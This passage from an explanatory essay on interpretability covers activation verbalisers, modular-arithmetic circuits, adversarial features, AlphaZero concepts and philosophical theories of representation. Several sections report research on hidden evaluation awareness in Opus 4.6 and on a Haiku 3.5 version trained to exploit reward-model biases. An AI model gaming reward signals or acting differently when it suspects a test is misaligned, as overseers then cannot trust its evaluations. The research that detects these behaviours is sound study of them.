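The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number even when the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the hidden state, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The setting was fragile, though, and the model's original tendency to give even numbers did not appear when they used the public version of the model.

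#### False claims

The descriptions often make false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims substantial, and it stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

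If a claim reflects the hidden state, removing it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The test can only use claims about the input, which people can verify, because there is no comparable record of what the model was "thinking".

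The researchers therefore tested such claims indirectly, by looking for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being evaluated. They described the states at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its output. In ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. In one scenario, the model's output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, so the method misses some cases.

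#### Knowledge in the translator

A verbaliser is a full language model and can make inferences that the target model has not made. One experiment shows how hard it can be to tell the verbaliser's inferences from the target's. Researchers trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about a made-up Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The target learned to exploit those biases. Descriptions of its hidden states sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the autoencoder's own training texts never mentioned it.

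But the verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the study. A hidden state with only a vague hint of these biases might have been enough for it to supply the name. There is some evidence that the state matters too. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which would be surprising if the verbaliser were only repeating information from its weights. A better test would use a verbaliser that had never been trained on information about the study. That may be feasible, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to work on other versions of the same model, although they did not study this carefully.

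## Internal computation that has no human name

An internal state that affects the output but has no known counterpart outside the network may lack a name for different reasons. It may be *not yet named*, meaning that a short, exact description exists but nobody has found it. It may be *nameable only by role*, meaning that we can say what it does within the computation but can't match it with anything in the input or output. Or it may be *unnameable*, meaning that no description a person could use would predict when it is active. We often can't tell which is true from a list of the inputs that activate the state most strongly, because the list may look equally meaningless in all three cases.

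### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the correct sums as labels, and eventually got almost all the other pairs right too.

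The network had learned to place numbers around a circle and add their angles. We can follow the method by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5. If each number is worth a fifth of a turn, 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. The cosine and sine of each angle are

3 → (−0.81, −0.59)
4 → (0.31, −0.95)

The standard formulas for the sum of two angles then give

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81
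sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

This is the point at 144 degrees, which is where 2 lies on the circle. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is highest when c is at the same angle as the sum:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The trained network avoided this problem by using five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is one short of a full turn. But it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42 on the other four. If the circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer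 gets 5.

Nanda and colleagues found this pattern with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using the sines and cosines from a single circle explained over 85% of the variation in activation. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would probably have missed the pattern. On the circle with 42 steps, for instance, the numbers with the highest cosines are 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70, which look random unless you know the formula.

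They then tested whether the network used these quantities. Replacing the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from their formulas left accuracy unchanged. The output weights read the sines and cosines of the sum along ten directions, two for each circle. Keeping only the part of the activations along those directions halved the loss, while removing that part raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

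The sines and cosines were unidentified until someone worked out the algorithm. They are now grounded states with an exact description that depends only on the two input numbers. We have no such description of VGG-16's airplane unit. Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, when it still did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Accuracy on new pairs rose only later, as weight decay removed the answers that the network had memorised.

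#### Multiplication and the wrong transform

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but for some time their method looked much less orderly than their method for addition. When researchers applied the Fourier transform that had worked well for addition, they found waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method looked disorderly because this was the wrong transform, since the network first turns multiplication into addition.

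We can multiply numbers modulo 5 by adding angles because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so every number except 0 is a power of 2. For example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. The powers repeat every four steps, so this is the same as 2¹, or 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. If we space the numbers evenly around a circle in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, starting with 1 at angle zero, each increase of 1 in the exponent is a quarter turn, so adding angles adds exponents.

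A transform based on this order left only a few frequencies, and the neurons fell into clear groups. So these states had a simple description that nobody had named yet, although they had looked like good candidates for having none. When researchers can't interpret a state, they may just be looking in the wrong coordinates.

An explanation of one network may not fit another trained on the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for modular addition. But similar mechanisms can appear in different kinds of networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, on addition problems with numbers shown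 as pictures. This model too combined waves using the formulas for adding angles.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers can rely on patterns that are real but invisible to people. Adversarial images provide evidence of this. For example, VGG-16 classified the ski resort photograph as a bedroom after tiny changes to the photograph's pixels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes can add a genuine clue to the wrong category.

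"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number f(x) that can be calculated from an image x. For two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after someone makes the small change to each image that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

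Suppose each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. The values average 0.51 in one category and 0.49 in the other, and individual values vary randomly by about 0.2. A single pixel is almost useless for identifying the category. But the average of all 3,072 varies by only about 0.004, so we can identify the category over 99% of the time by checking whether the average is above or below 0.5. Lowering every pixel by 0.02 in an image from the brighter category would be very hard to see, but it would move the average below 0.5. The average is therefore a useful but non-robust feature.

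#### The relabelled training set

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the patterns were the only useful clues. For each photograph, they chose a wrong category, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and changed the pixels slightly until a trained classifier gave that answer. They then added the changed photograph to the new set with the label "cat", though a person would still see a dog.

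They trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. In one version of the training set, they chose the new category at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog to the cat category.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
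| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels follow a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. The 43.7% is more striking than the 63.3%, because the visible shapes in that training set pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned "things shaped like dogs are cats" would get ordinary dogs wrong every time. The new network must have learned a good deal from the small changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

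The patterns are probably not peculiar to the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues used to make the changes. They trained five different architectures on the set with the fixed rule. The architectures that learned most from it were also the most easily fooled, after normal training, by images designed to fool the original classifier. We would expect this if the networks were learning the same patterns from the data.

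#### Later disputes

Some adversarial images have a different explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. Training on those images did not produce a good classifier, so the changes evidently contained no useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. Both explanations can be right, since the relabelling experiment only has to show that some changes contain useful patterns.

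Goh further objected that a little visible information had leaked into the photographs with random labels, enough to give slight accuracy. This matters less for the photographs relabelled by a fixed rule, where visible information would make the new network do worse. Goh also argued that the formal definition is too broad, because a visible feature mixed with useless noise could count as useful but non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agree that the definition is too broad, but reply that a network trained on such mixtures would not have classified ordinary photographs correctly.

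The experiment doesn't identify the hidden units that carry these patterns or show what the patterns are. The patterns may be present in units that already have names. When VGG-16 mistook the ski resort for a bedroom, its bed units became active although the picture contained no beds. Those units may respond both to visible beds and to some faint pattern that tends to accompany beds in photographs, in which case the name "bed unit" describes only part of what activates them.

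A pattern can be invisible to people and still have a simple name. In the example with 3,072 pixels, the pattern was average brightness, which anyone could measure with a computer. The evidence does not show whether the real patterns have equally short descriptions or depend on thousands of pixels in a way that nobody can summarise.

### Chess concepts taught by example

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses the network to explore what might follow each move. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although nothing in its training had encouraged it to play like a person.

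Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for concepts that people might not have. They started from sequences of moves that AlphaZero considered in its search. In each case, they compared the line of play it preferred with one it judged to be worse, and looked for a direction v in a hidden layer such that

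v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the layer's activation vector for the preferred line and z⁻ is the vector for the other. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 0) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) along the other. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 4 for the preferred line but 1 and 2 for the other, so it would qualify. The researchers looked for directions with few non-zero weights, to leave out anything irrelevant. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

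Many directions could meet these conditions by accident, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. First, they trained another chess-playing network that hadn't learned the concept on example positions, and checked whether it improved faster at similar positions. Second, they kept only directions that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. In two late layers, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games.

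One concept led AlphaZero to give up what looked like a winning attack. White's queen and rooks were near Black's exposed king, and most players would have used a rook to take a pawn or piece on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side. This plan was slow and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only way to keep White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

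Researchers taught concepts from AlphaZero to four top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, using examples instead of names. The players first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions that called for the same concepts. After the teaching, they chose AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind the moves.

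This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only four players took part, and comparing their scores before and after can't rule out that some of the improvement came from practice with this kind of position. The players could also have learned to recognise what AlphaZero tends to do without learning the exact concept the direction represents. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, so the main thing new about them may be when they apply.

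If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned something that had no name and was hard to put into words. In that case, people could eventually name the concepts, though a precise label might take years of use to develop, as labels for other chess ideas did. We can learn little from the study about less accessible parts of AlphaZero, because the researchers filtered out any direction that another network couldn't learn from examples, and we'd expect to find anything unnameable among those directions.

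### Variables that only the program explains

Dictionaries of directions, such as those from sparse autoencoders, encourage the strong feature hypothesis, the view that every part of a network's computation consists of directions that each stand for one simple thing, such as dogs or Arabic text. If so, a large enough dictionary would describe the network completely. The weaker claim that many directions stand for recognisable things has much more support.

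Some researchers who work on these methods doubt the strong version. They point out that an internal variable can be simple and important without standing for anything in the input or output. A loop counter in an ordinary computer program is an example. This program multiplies two positive whole numbers by repeated addition:

1. Set *total* to 0 and *i* to 0.
2. Add the second number to *total*, and add 1 to *i*.
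3. If *i* is less than the first number, go back to step 2. Otherwise, give *total* as the answer.

When a program computes 3 × 4 by repeated addition, *total* goes through 4, 8 and 12 while *i* goes through 1, 2 and 3. Suppose that one hidden unit is active whenever *i* is 2, and that a researcher can see only the unit, the inputs and the outputs. The unit is active at some point for 2 × 9, 3 × 4 and 50 × 7, whose answers are 18, 12 and 350. The researcher might eventually notice that the first number is always at least 2. That description perfectly predicts which inputs activate the unit, but it leaves out the unit's role, which is to record that the program has done two additions. We can name the unit only by that role, and we need to know the program to do so.

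A transformer's early layers pass intermediate results to later ones, though it doesn't run a loop like this in a single pass through its layers. Some of these results probably don't match anything in the text. Automatic scoring would not identify which ones, because a description can predict a unit's activity well and still fail to capture what the unit does in the network.

#### More than one set of features

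The strong hypothesis also requires one correct list of features, but the features in a dictionary can depend on its size. A large enough dictionary could even have a separate feature for every example it was trained on, which would explain nothing.

Different parts of a network might also use different features of the same activation. Suppose two hidden coordinates represent an animal's size and furriness, and an elephant is (4, 1). One part of the network uses the elephant direction to recall where elephants live, while another uses only the furriness coordinate to predict whether the animal is a risk to someone with an allergy. We can describe the activation as one elephant, or as 4 units of size and 1 of furriness. Each description makes one part of the network easy to understand and the other confusing, but a dictionary that included both at full strength would give (8, 2), twice the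 real vector.

#### Finding the role

Defenders of interpretability research can reply that researchers can still find a state's role by tracing which weights write to it and which read from it. Nanda and colleagues did this with the modular addition network. They examined both which inputs activated the neurons and what the output weights read from them, and so established that the network was computing the cosine and sine of a sum. In the elephant example, starting from the two parts of the network would reveal both the direction for elephants and the one for furriness.

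This is a good reply in principle, but so far it has much better support in small networks. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work and their measures are specific to small networks on one task. Arora and colleagues found the Dallas circuit in a version of Llama 3.1 and named its "say a capital" group of neurons after the group's effect on the answer, so role names are already in use. But they left most of the circuit's neurons unexplained, and those might have similar roles or be hard to describe at all.

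Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses information about line length even though no numbers appear under the Jacobian lens. This is not good evidence for variables that can be explained only by their role in the computation. The number of characters since the last line break is a property of the text, and a probe could look for it. The state that carries this information may therefore just be unnamed so far, or missing from one method's vocabulary.

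There may also be knowledge that no single internal state contains. AlphaZero might prefer one move to another because its search examined many continuations and found that the preferred move usually led to better positions. The final preference is stored somewhere, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. We could still explain such a decision by describing the process, but there would be no internal state to name.

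### Whether people need new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for the concepts machines use. Their premise is that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit whose activation correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name, such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version, so that nobody assumes it matches the human idea of sentiment.

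A new word also needs a useful level of detail. A word for the exact position of every chair around a table would rarely be needed, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues think a complete map of a network's circuits would be too detailed to help people understand the network. They compare it with the map of every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans*, which biologists have had for years without fully understanding the worm.

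One objection to coining new words is that we can combine existing ones into longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible for any concept, but they argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine, whereas a word like "house" combines easily with others to make "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient. But if existing words may already be able to describe these concepts, the paper's claim is weaker than its title suggests.

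Another objection is that machines will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts is more likely to widen once machines outperform people, and that people will still be unable to reason about adversarial examples. Colin and colleagues found no significant link between how well vision models performed and how easily people understood their features, which gives some support to the idea that better performance doesn't lead models to share human concepts.

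Hewitt and colleagues also added new words to a language model. They trained an input vector for each word on examples of preferred and less preferred responses, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The word could then be used in an ordinary prompt. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. A third captured the model's own standard for a good response, which researchers could study by asking for answers that met it.

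The first two words were for human concepts that already had names, so they show that a model can learn a new word from people. Only the third tests whether people can learn a word from a model, and people could already describe its meaning in English well enough to use, as "the kind of response this model rates highly".

Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. They think new words will help most with concepts just beyond what people know, as the chess concepts were for the grandmasters. Someone could invent a word for the invisible patterns in photographs, but nobody could tell by looking which photographs it applied to.

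## What would make an internal state be about something

Naming a state "sentiment-M" does not settle what it stands for. Philosophers who work on this question distinguish a state's *vehicle* from its *content*, which interpretability researchers often conflate. The vehicle is the item inside the system that affects its processing, such as a hidden unit, a direction or a pattern of activations. The content is what the vehicle is about, such as airplanes or plural nouns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" for both, so "the network has a curve feature" might describe part of the network or part of a picture.

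The dispute over units and directions was about which parts of a network carry content. Even if researchers agreed that single units do, they could still disagree about whether unit 150 of VGG-16 is about airplanes, wings or airfields. A theory of content has to explain what would make one of these answers correct.

### Correlation and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever it correlates with. Baker and colleagues say "representation" is commonly used this way in machine learning, where any function of the data counts as a representation of it. By this standard, your heart rate represents how excited you are, and your excitement also represents your heart rate, because correlation works in both directions.

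Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain a deeper difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1987 and called the disjunction problem. Suppose an animal's brain has a state that occurs when it sees a dog, and that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers the same state. We would like to say that the animal mistook the horse for a dog. But if the state has occurred 120 times, for 100 dogs and 20 dimly lit horses, "dog" fits 83% of the cases, while "dog or dimly lit horse" fits all of them. If the best correlation determines the content, the state means "dog or dimly lit horse", and the animal was right about the horse. Any mistake can be absorbed into the content this way, so no state could ever be wrong.

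Unit 150 has the same problem. It is also active for many photographs of things other than airplanes, so "airplane, or any of those other things" describes its activity better than "airplane" does. Anyone interpreting the unit must also choose which cause of its activity the unit is about. An airplane affects the unit only through light, pixels and the activations of earlier layers, and the unit correlates more closely with the pixels than with the airplane.

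Baker and colleagues use another example to show that information can't explain mistakes. A person who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach the wrong way for objects. The person's visual states still carry as much information about where things are as before, because a swap can be reversed, so the amount of information does not reveal the error. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) likewise distinguishes information about a cause, which is always true, from a representation, which can be false.

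The same paper compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature because both warm up in the sun. A natural reply is that only the thermometer has the function of indicating temperature, so only the thermometer can be faulty.

### Function and history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories in the 1980s that tie content to function. In Landau and Keren's summary, a state is about what it has the function of indicating, and that function comes from the system's history. If animals kept the dog state because it helped their ancestors deal with dogs, the state is about dogs. The dimly lit horses are not part of the reason animals kept the state, so a response to one of them is an error.

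Training can play the role for artificial networks that natural selection plays for organisms. The philosopher Nicholas Shea describes representations as internal items that have some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and that interact to perform a task. He counts both learning and natural selection among the processes that stabilise such arrangements. In the earlier bedroom example, a unit became more responsive to beds because its activity lowered the loss on bedroom photographs. Under a function theory, the unit could therefore be about beds, if beds explain the lower loss.

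This excludes many accidental triggers, but it may still leave more than one answer. Suppose every airplane in VGG-16's training photographs had a tail fin, and every tail fin belonged to an airplane. Then "airplane" and "tail fin" would explain a unit's training equally well. New photographs could show which of the two the unit responds to now, but not which it was trained to detect, because the two always appeared together in training.

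Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models are also trained in stages with different objectives, first pre-training and then tuning, and that it is unclear whether learning from examples in a prompt should count as another stage. BERT's CLS state was first trained for next-sentence prediction. If BERT is then fine-tuned to judge grammar, a coordinate of that state might acquire a second function while keeping some trace of the first.

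The best-known objection to these theories is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of a person. Swampman would behave just like the original, but he has no history of selection or learning, so on the classical theories his internal states are about nothing. In the equivalent case for BERT, a random number generator happens to produce all 110 million trained weights, and the resulting network would fill in every missing word just as BERT does.

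Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts part of this conclusion. A new Swampman would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. The accidental BERT would acquire content more slowly, because its weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. The objection doesn't affect real copies of BERT, whose weights come from a trained network. But it does show that, under a function theory, content depends on something that examining the weights could not reveal.

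### Structural correspondence

Another family of theories holds that internal states have content because the relations among them match relations among other things. A map of a coastline is useful for a similar reason, since distances between its marks match distances between places. Artiga (2024) explains that philosophers use this idea to identify processes that are hard to explain without talking about representations, in reply to critics who think cognitive science could do without representations.

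BERT's hidden states have some structure of this kind, since the structural probe found distances that roughly match distances in a sentence's parse tree. The network that learned modular addition has a more exact example, because turning around its circles matches adding numbers. But the same circle can match addition in more than one way. With five numbers on the circle, we could read each position as standing for its usual number, or for twice that number modulo 5:

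| Angle in degrees | 0 | 72 | 144 | 216 | 288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubled reading | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

When the network combines 216 and 288 degrees to get 144, the usual reading is 3 + 4 = 2 (modulo 5). Doubling each number gives 1 + 3 = 4, which is also correct, and the same is true of every other sum. The structure of the circle therefore doesn't determine which position stands for 3. The position at 216 degrees stands for 3 because the network moves there when its input is the token for 3, so a structural theory also has to include causes or use.

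Similar structure in different models has the same limitation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging because they all approximate one underlying reality. Their evidence is that pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model tend to have similar activations in another, and that this agreement grows as models improve. Landau and Keren object that the same inputs can be similar in two models without anything determining what the models' states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the agreement disappeared after they corrected for chance matches, which are more likely in larger models, though some agreement on local structure remained.

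### Causal role

According to a causal-role theory, a state's content comes from what produces it, what it combines with and what it leads to. The theory suits internal variables that don't correspond to anything in the input or output, such as the loop counter in the multiplication program.

But a unit's role within a network does not always determine what the unit is about. In the small network used earlier, h2 has the same role whether the inputs are takings or temperatures. Harding says defenders of the theory can respond by adding a separate account of reference, or by extending the role beyond the network to include the causes of its inputs and the effects of its outputs. It is less obvious what those causes and effects would be for a network trained only on text.

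### Harding's three conditions

Harding takes conditions for representation that many philosophers accept and turns them into experiments on neural networks. She asks whether a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, while the network performs a particular task. She treats the conditions as building blocks that different theories of representation can adapt, not as a complete definition.

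In her imagined example, a BERT model fine-tuned to judge grammar wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation can be true only if BERT represents parts of speech and can get one wrong.

*Information* requires the activations to carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe and checks it on new sentences. The probe's average cross-entropy loss gives a lower limit on the information:

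information ≥ uncertainty about the property − probe's loss

If a word is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the uncertainty about its part of speech is 1 bit. If a probe predicts the part of speech with a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. Harding argues that success on new sentences also rules out coincidental correlations.

*Use* requires the network to rely on that information for its task. To test this, the researcher makes the information less available, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and checks whether performance falls. For example, if a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.9 and "verb" 0.1, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and a change that moves both probabilities to 0.5 raises it to 1 bit. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activations, so Harding requires the change to make every probe that could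 plausibly stand in for those layers less certain. She suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

Removing one kind of information from a model without affecting anything else is difficult. To choose "waves" over "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT might use both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If removing the information about number also damages the information about structure, a fall in performance doesn't show which of them BERT was using. Williams and colleagues report that Harding makes this criticism of iterative nullspace projection, the method used in the original amnesic probing experiments.

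*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations could in principle be wrong. Harding counts them as wrong when they lead the rest of the network to process an input as if it had a label it doesn't have. She tests for this with an intervention called "correct". In the imagined case, this would mean changing the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

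*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes similar conditions on information and use but leaves out misrepresentation. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own, so criteria for diagnosing representations needn't include misrepresentation. It also argues that a general theory shouldn't make representation relative to a task. But without some other way to distinguish errors from correct responses, the dimly lit horse becomes part of the content again.

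### Three internal states compared

The published evidence that these conditions are met varies greatly in strength across unit 150, unit 221 of BERT's CLS state, and the sine and cosine of a sum in the modular addition network.

| State and proposed content | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 150: airplanes | Shown | Not shown for this unit | Plausible but untested |
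| Unit 221: meanings of songs | Not shown | Not shown | Unclear without a settled content |
| Sine and cosine: the sum's position on a circle | Shown | Shown | Possible in principle |

Unit 150 carries information about airplanes, because its activation helped to identify them in a separate collection of photographs. The removal experiments on VGG-16 removed groups of units chosen for their effect on a scene, so they don't show how the network uses this one. A false alarm is also not always a misrepresentation. VGG-16's task was to recognise scenes, and if the unit responds to a kite on a beach but the network still classifies the scene as a beach, it has done that task correctly. If the network instead classified the scene as an airfield, and reducing the unit's activation restored the right answer, this would be evidence that the unit had misrepresented the kite as an airplane.

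Unit 221 fails earlier, because the sentences that activated it most strongly had different themes in different collections of text. Harding's conditions apply to a chosen set of inputs, so the unit could carry information about songs in Quora questions but not in sentences from novels, though those sentences alone can't show this. To test whether BERT uses the unit, researchers could set it to zero and measure the effect on BERT's next-sentence predictions.

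The evidence is strongest for the sine and cosine. Simple formulas predict the neurons' activity, and removing the directions that carry these values ruins the network's answers. To see how they could misrepresent a sum, suppose all five circles count equally and we move the state half a turn from its correct position on the circle with 35 steps. The right answer's total score falls from 5 to 3. The score of an answer that is 8 too high rises from about 1.4 to about 3.4, so the network ranks it above the right one. Moving the state back would restore the right answer.

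BERT's plural neuron comes between these cases. It carries information about number and affects BERT's output, but it also favours "scattered", which can go with a singular noun. This could be a mistake about plurals, or correct behaviour for a neuron that represents words that often precede plurals. Choosing between "plural" and "plural or likely to precede a plural" is Fodor's problem again, and the three conditions don't solve it without a view about the neuron's function.

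### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a more demanding way to test a state's role, because it compares the network with a whole algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

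One algorithm for this task has a variable S1 for whether the first pair matches and a variable S2 for whether the second pair matches, and answers yes if S1 and S2 agree. Now suppose a network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and computes

h1 = |x1 − x2|
h2 = |x3 − x4|
y = |h1 − h2|

where a y of 0 means yes. It looks as though h2 carries S2, with 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. To check, we run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is yes. We also run it on (0, 0, 1, 0), where h2 is 1. Then we run the first input again, but replace h2 with the 1 from the second. The network now gives y = 1, or no. The algorithm agrees, because if S1 is "match" and we set S2 to "mismatch", its answer is also no.

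The network implements the algorithm if swaps like this always have the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which their answers agree. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude followed the same logic, though it tested one intermediate step rather than a complete algorithm.

In a trained network, a variable may not correspond to any single unit. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study of networks trained on the matching task found no group of individual units that played the variables' roles. Rotating the layer's coordinates revealed the variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation in two steps, first re-expressing the network's activations with a reversible map and then matching the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables.

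A real network may follow the algorithm almost perfectly but treat one mismatched pair as a match. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented that pair, although an algorithm with the variable "matches, or is this particular pair" would fit the network better. Geiger and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm anyway: it may predict more, and a larger system may treat the odd response as an error to correct.

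### When every network implements every algorithm

The definition leaves open which maps researchers can use, and with a flexible map they can find a variable that no part of the network seems to hold. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal values. One is whether the first pair of inputs matches (S1), and the other is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The circuit has no separate value for whether the second pair matches (S2), but a map can recover S2 by comparing the two values, since the second pair matches exactly when they agree. But to change S1 while keeping S2 fixed, we would have to rewrite how the circuit computes its answer, not just replace one number.

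Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If there is no restriction on the maps, any algorithm for a task is implemented by any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible output.
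4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. Each hidden state identifies its input, so the map can assign it the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input. To imitate a swap, the map can output a hidden state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The map then performs the computation that we meant to find in the network.

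The researchers also trained such maps to see whether this happens in practice. On a matching task like the one above, maps limited to rotations and reflections worked much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. They even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, although the task has only two possible answers, yes and no.

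Another experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched it perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, the most flexible maps were almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

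This result is a serious problem for causal-role theories of content. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, its states play the roles of all the variables in those algorithms, and so have far too many contents.

#### Restricting the maps

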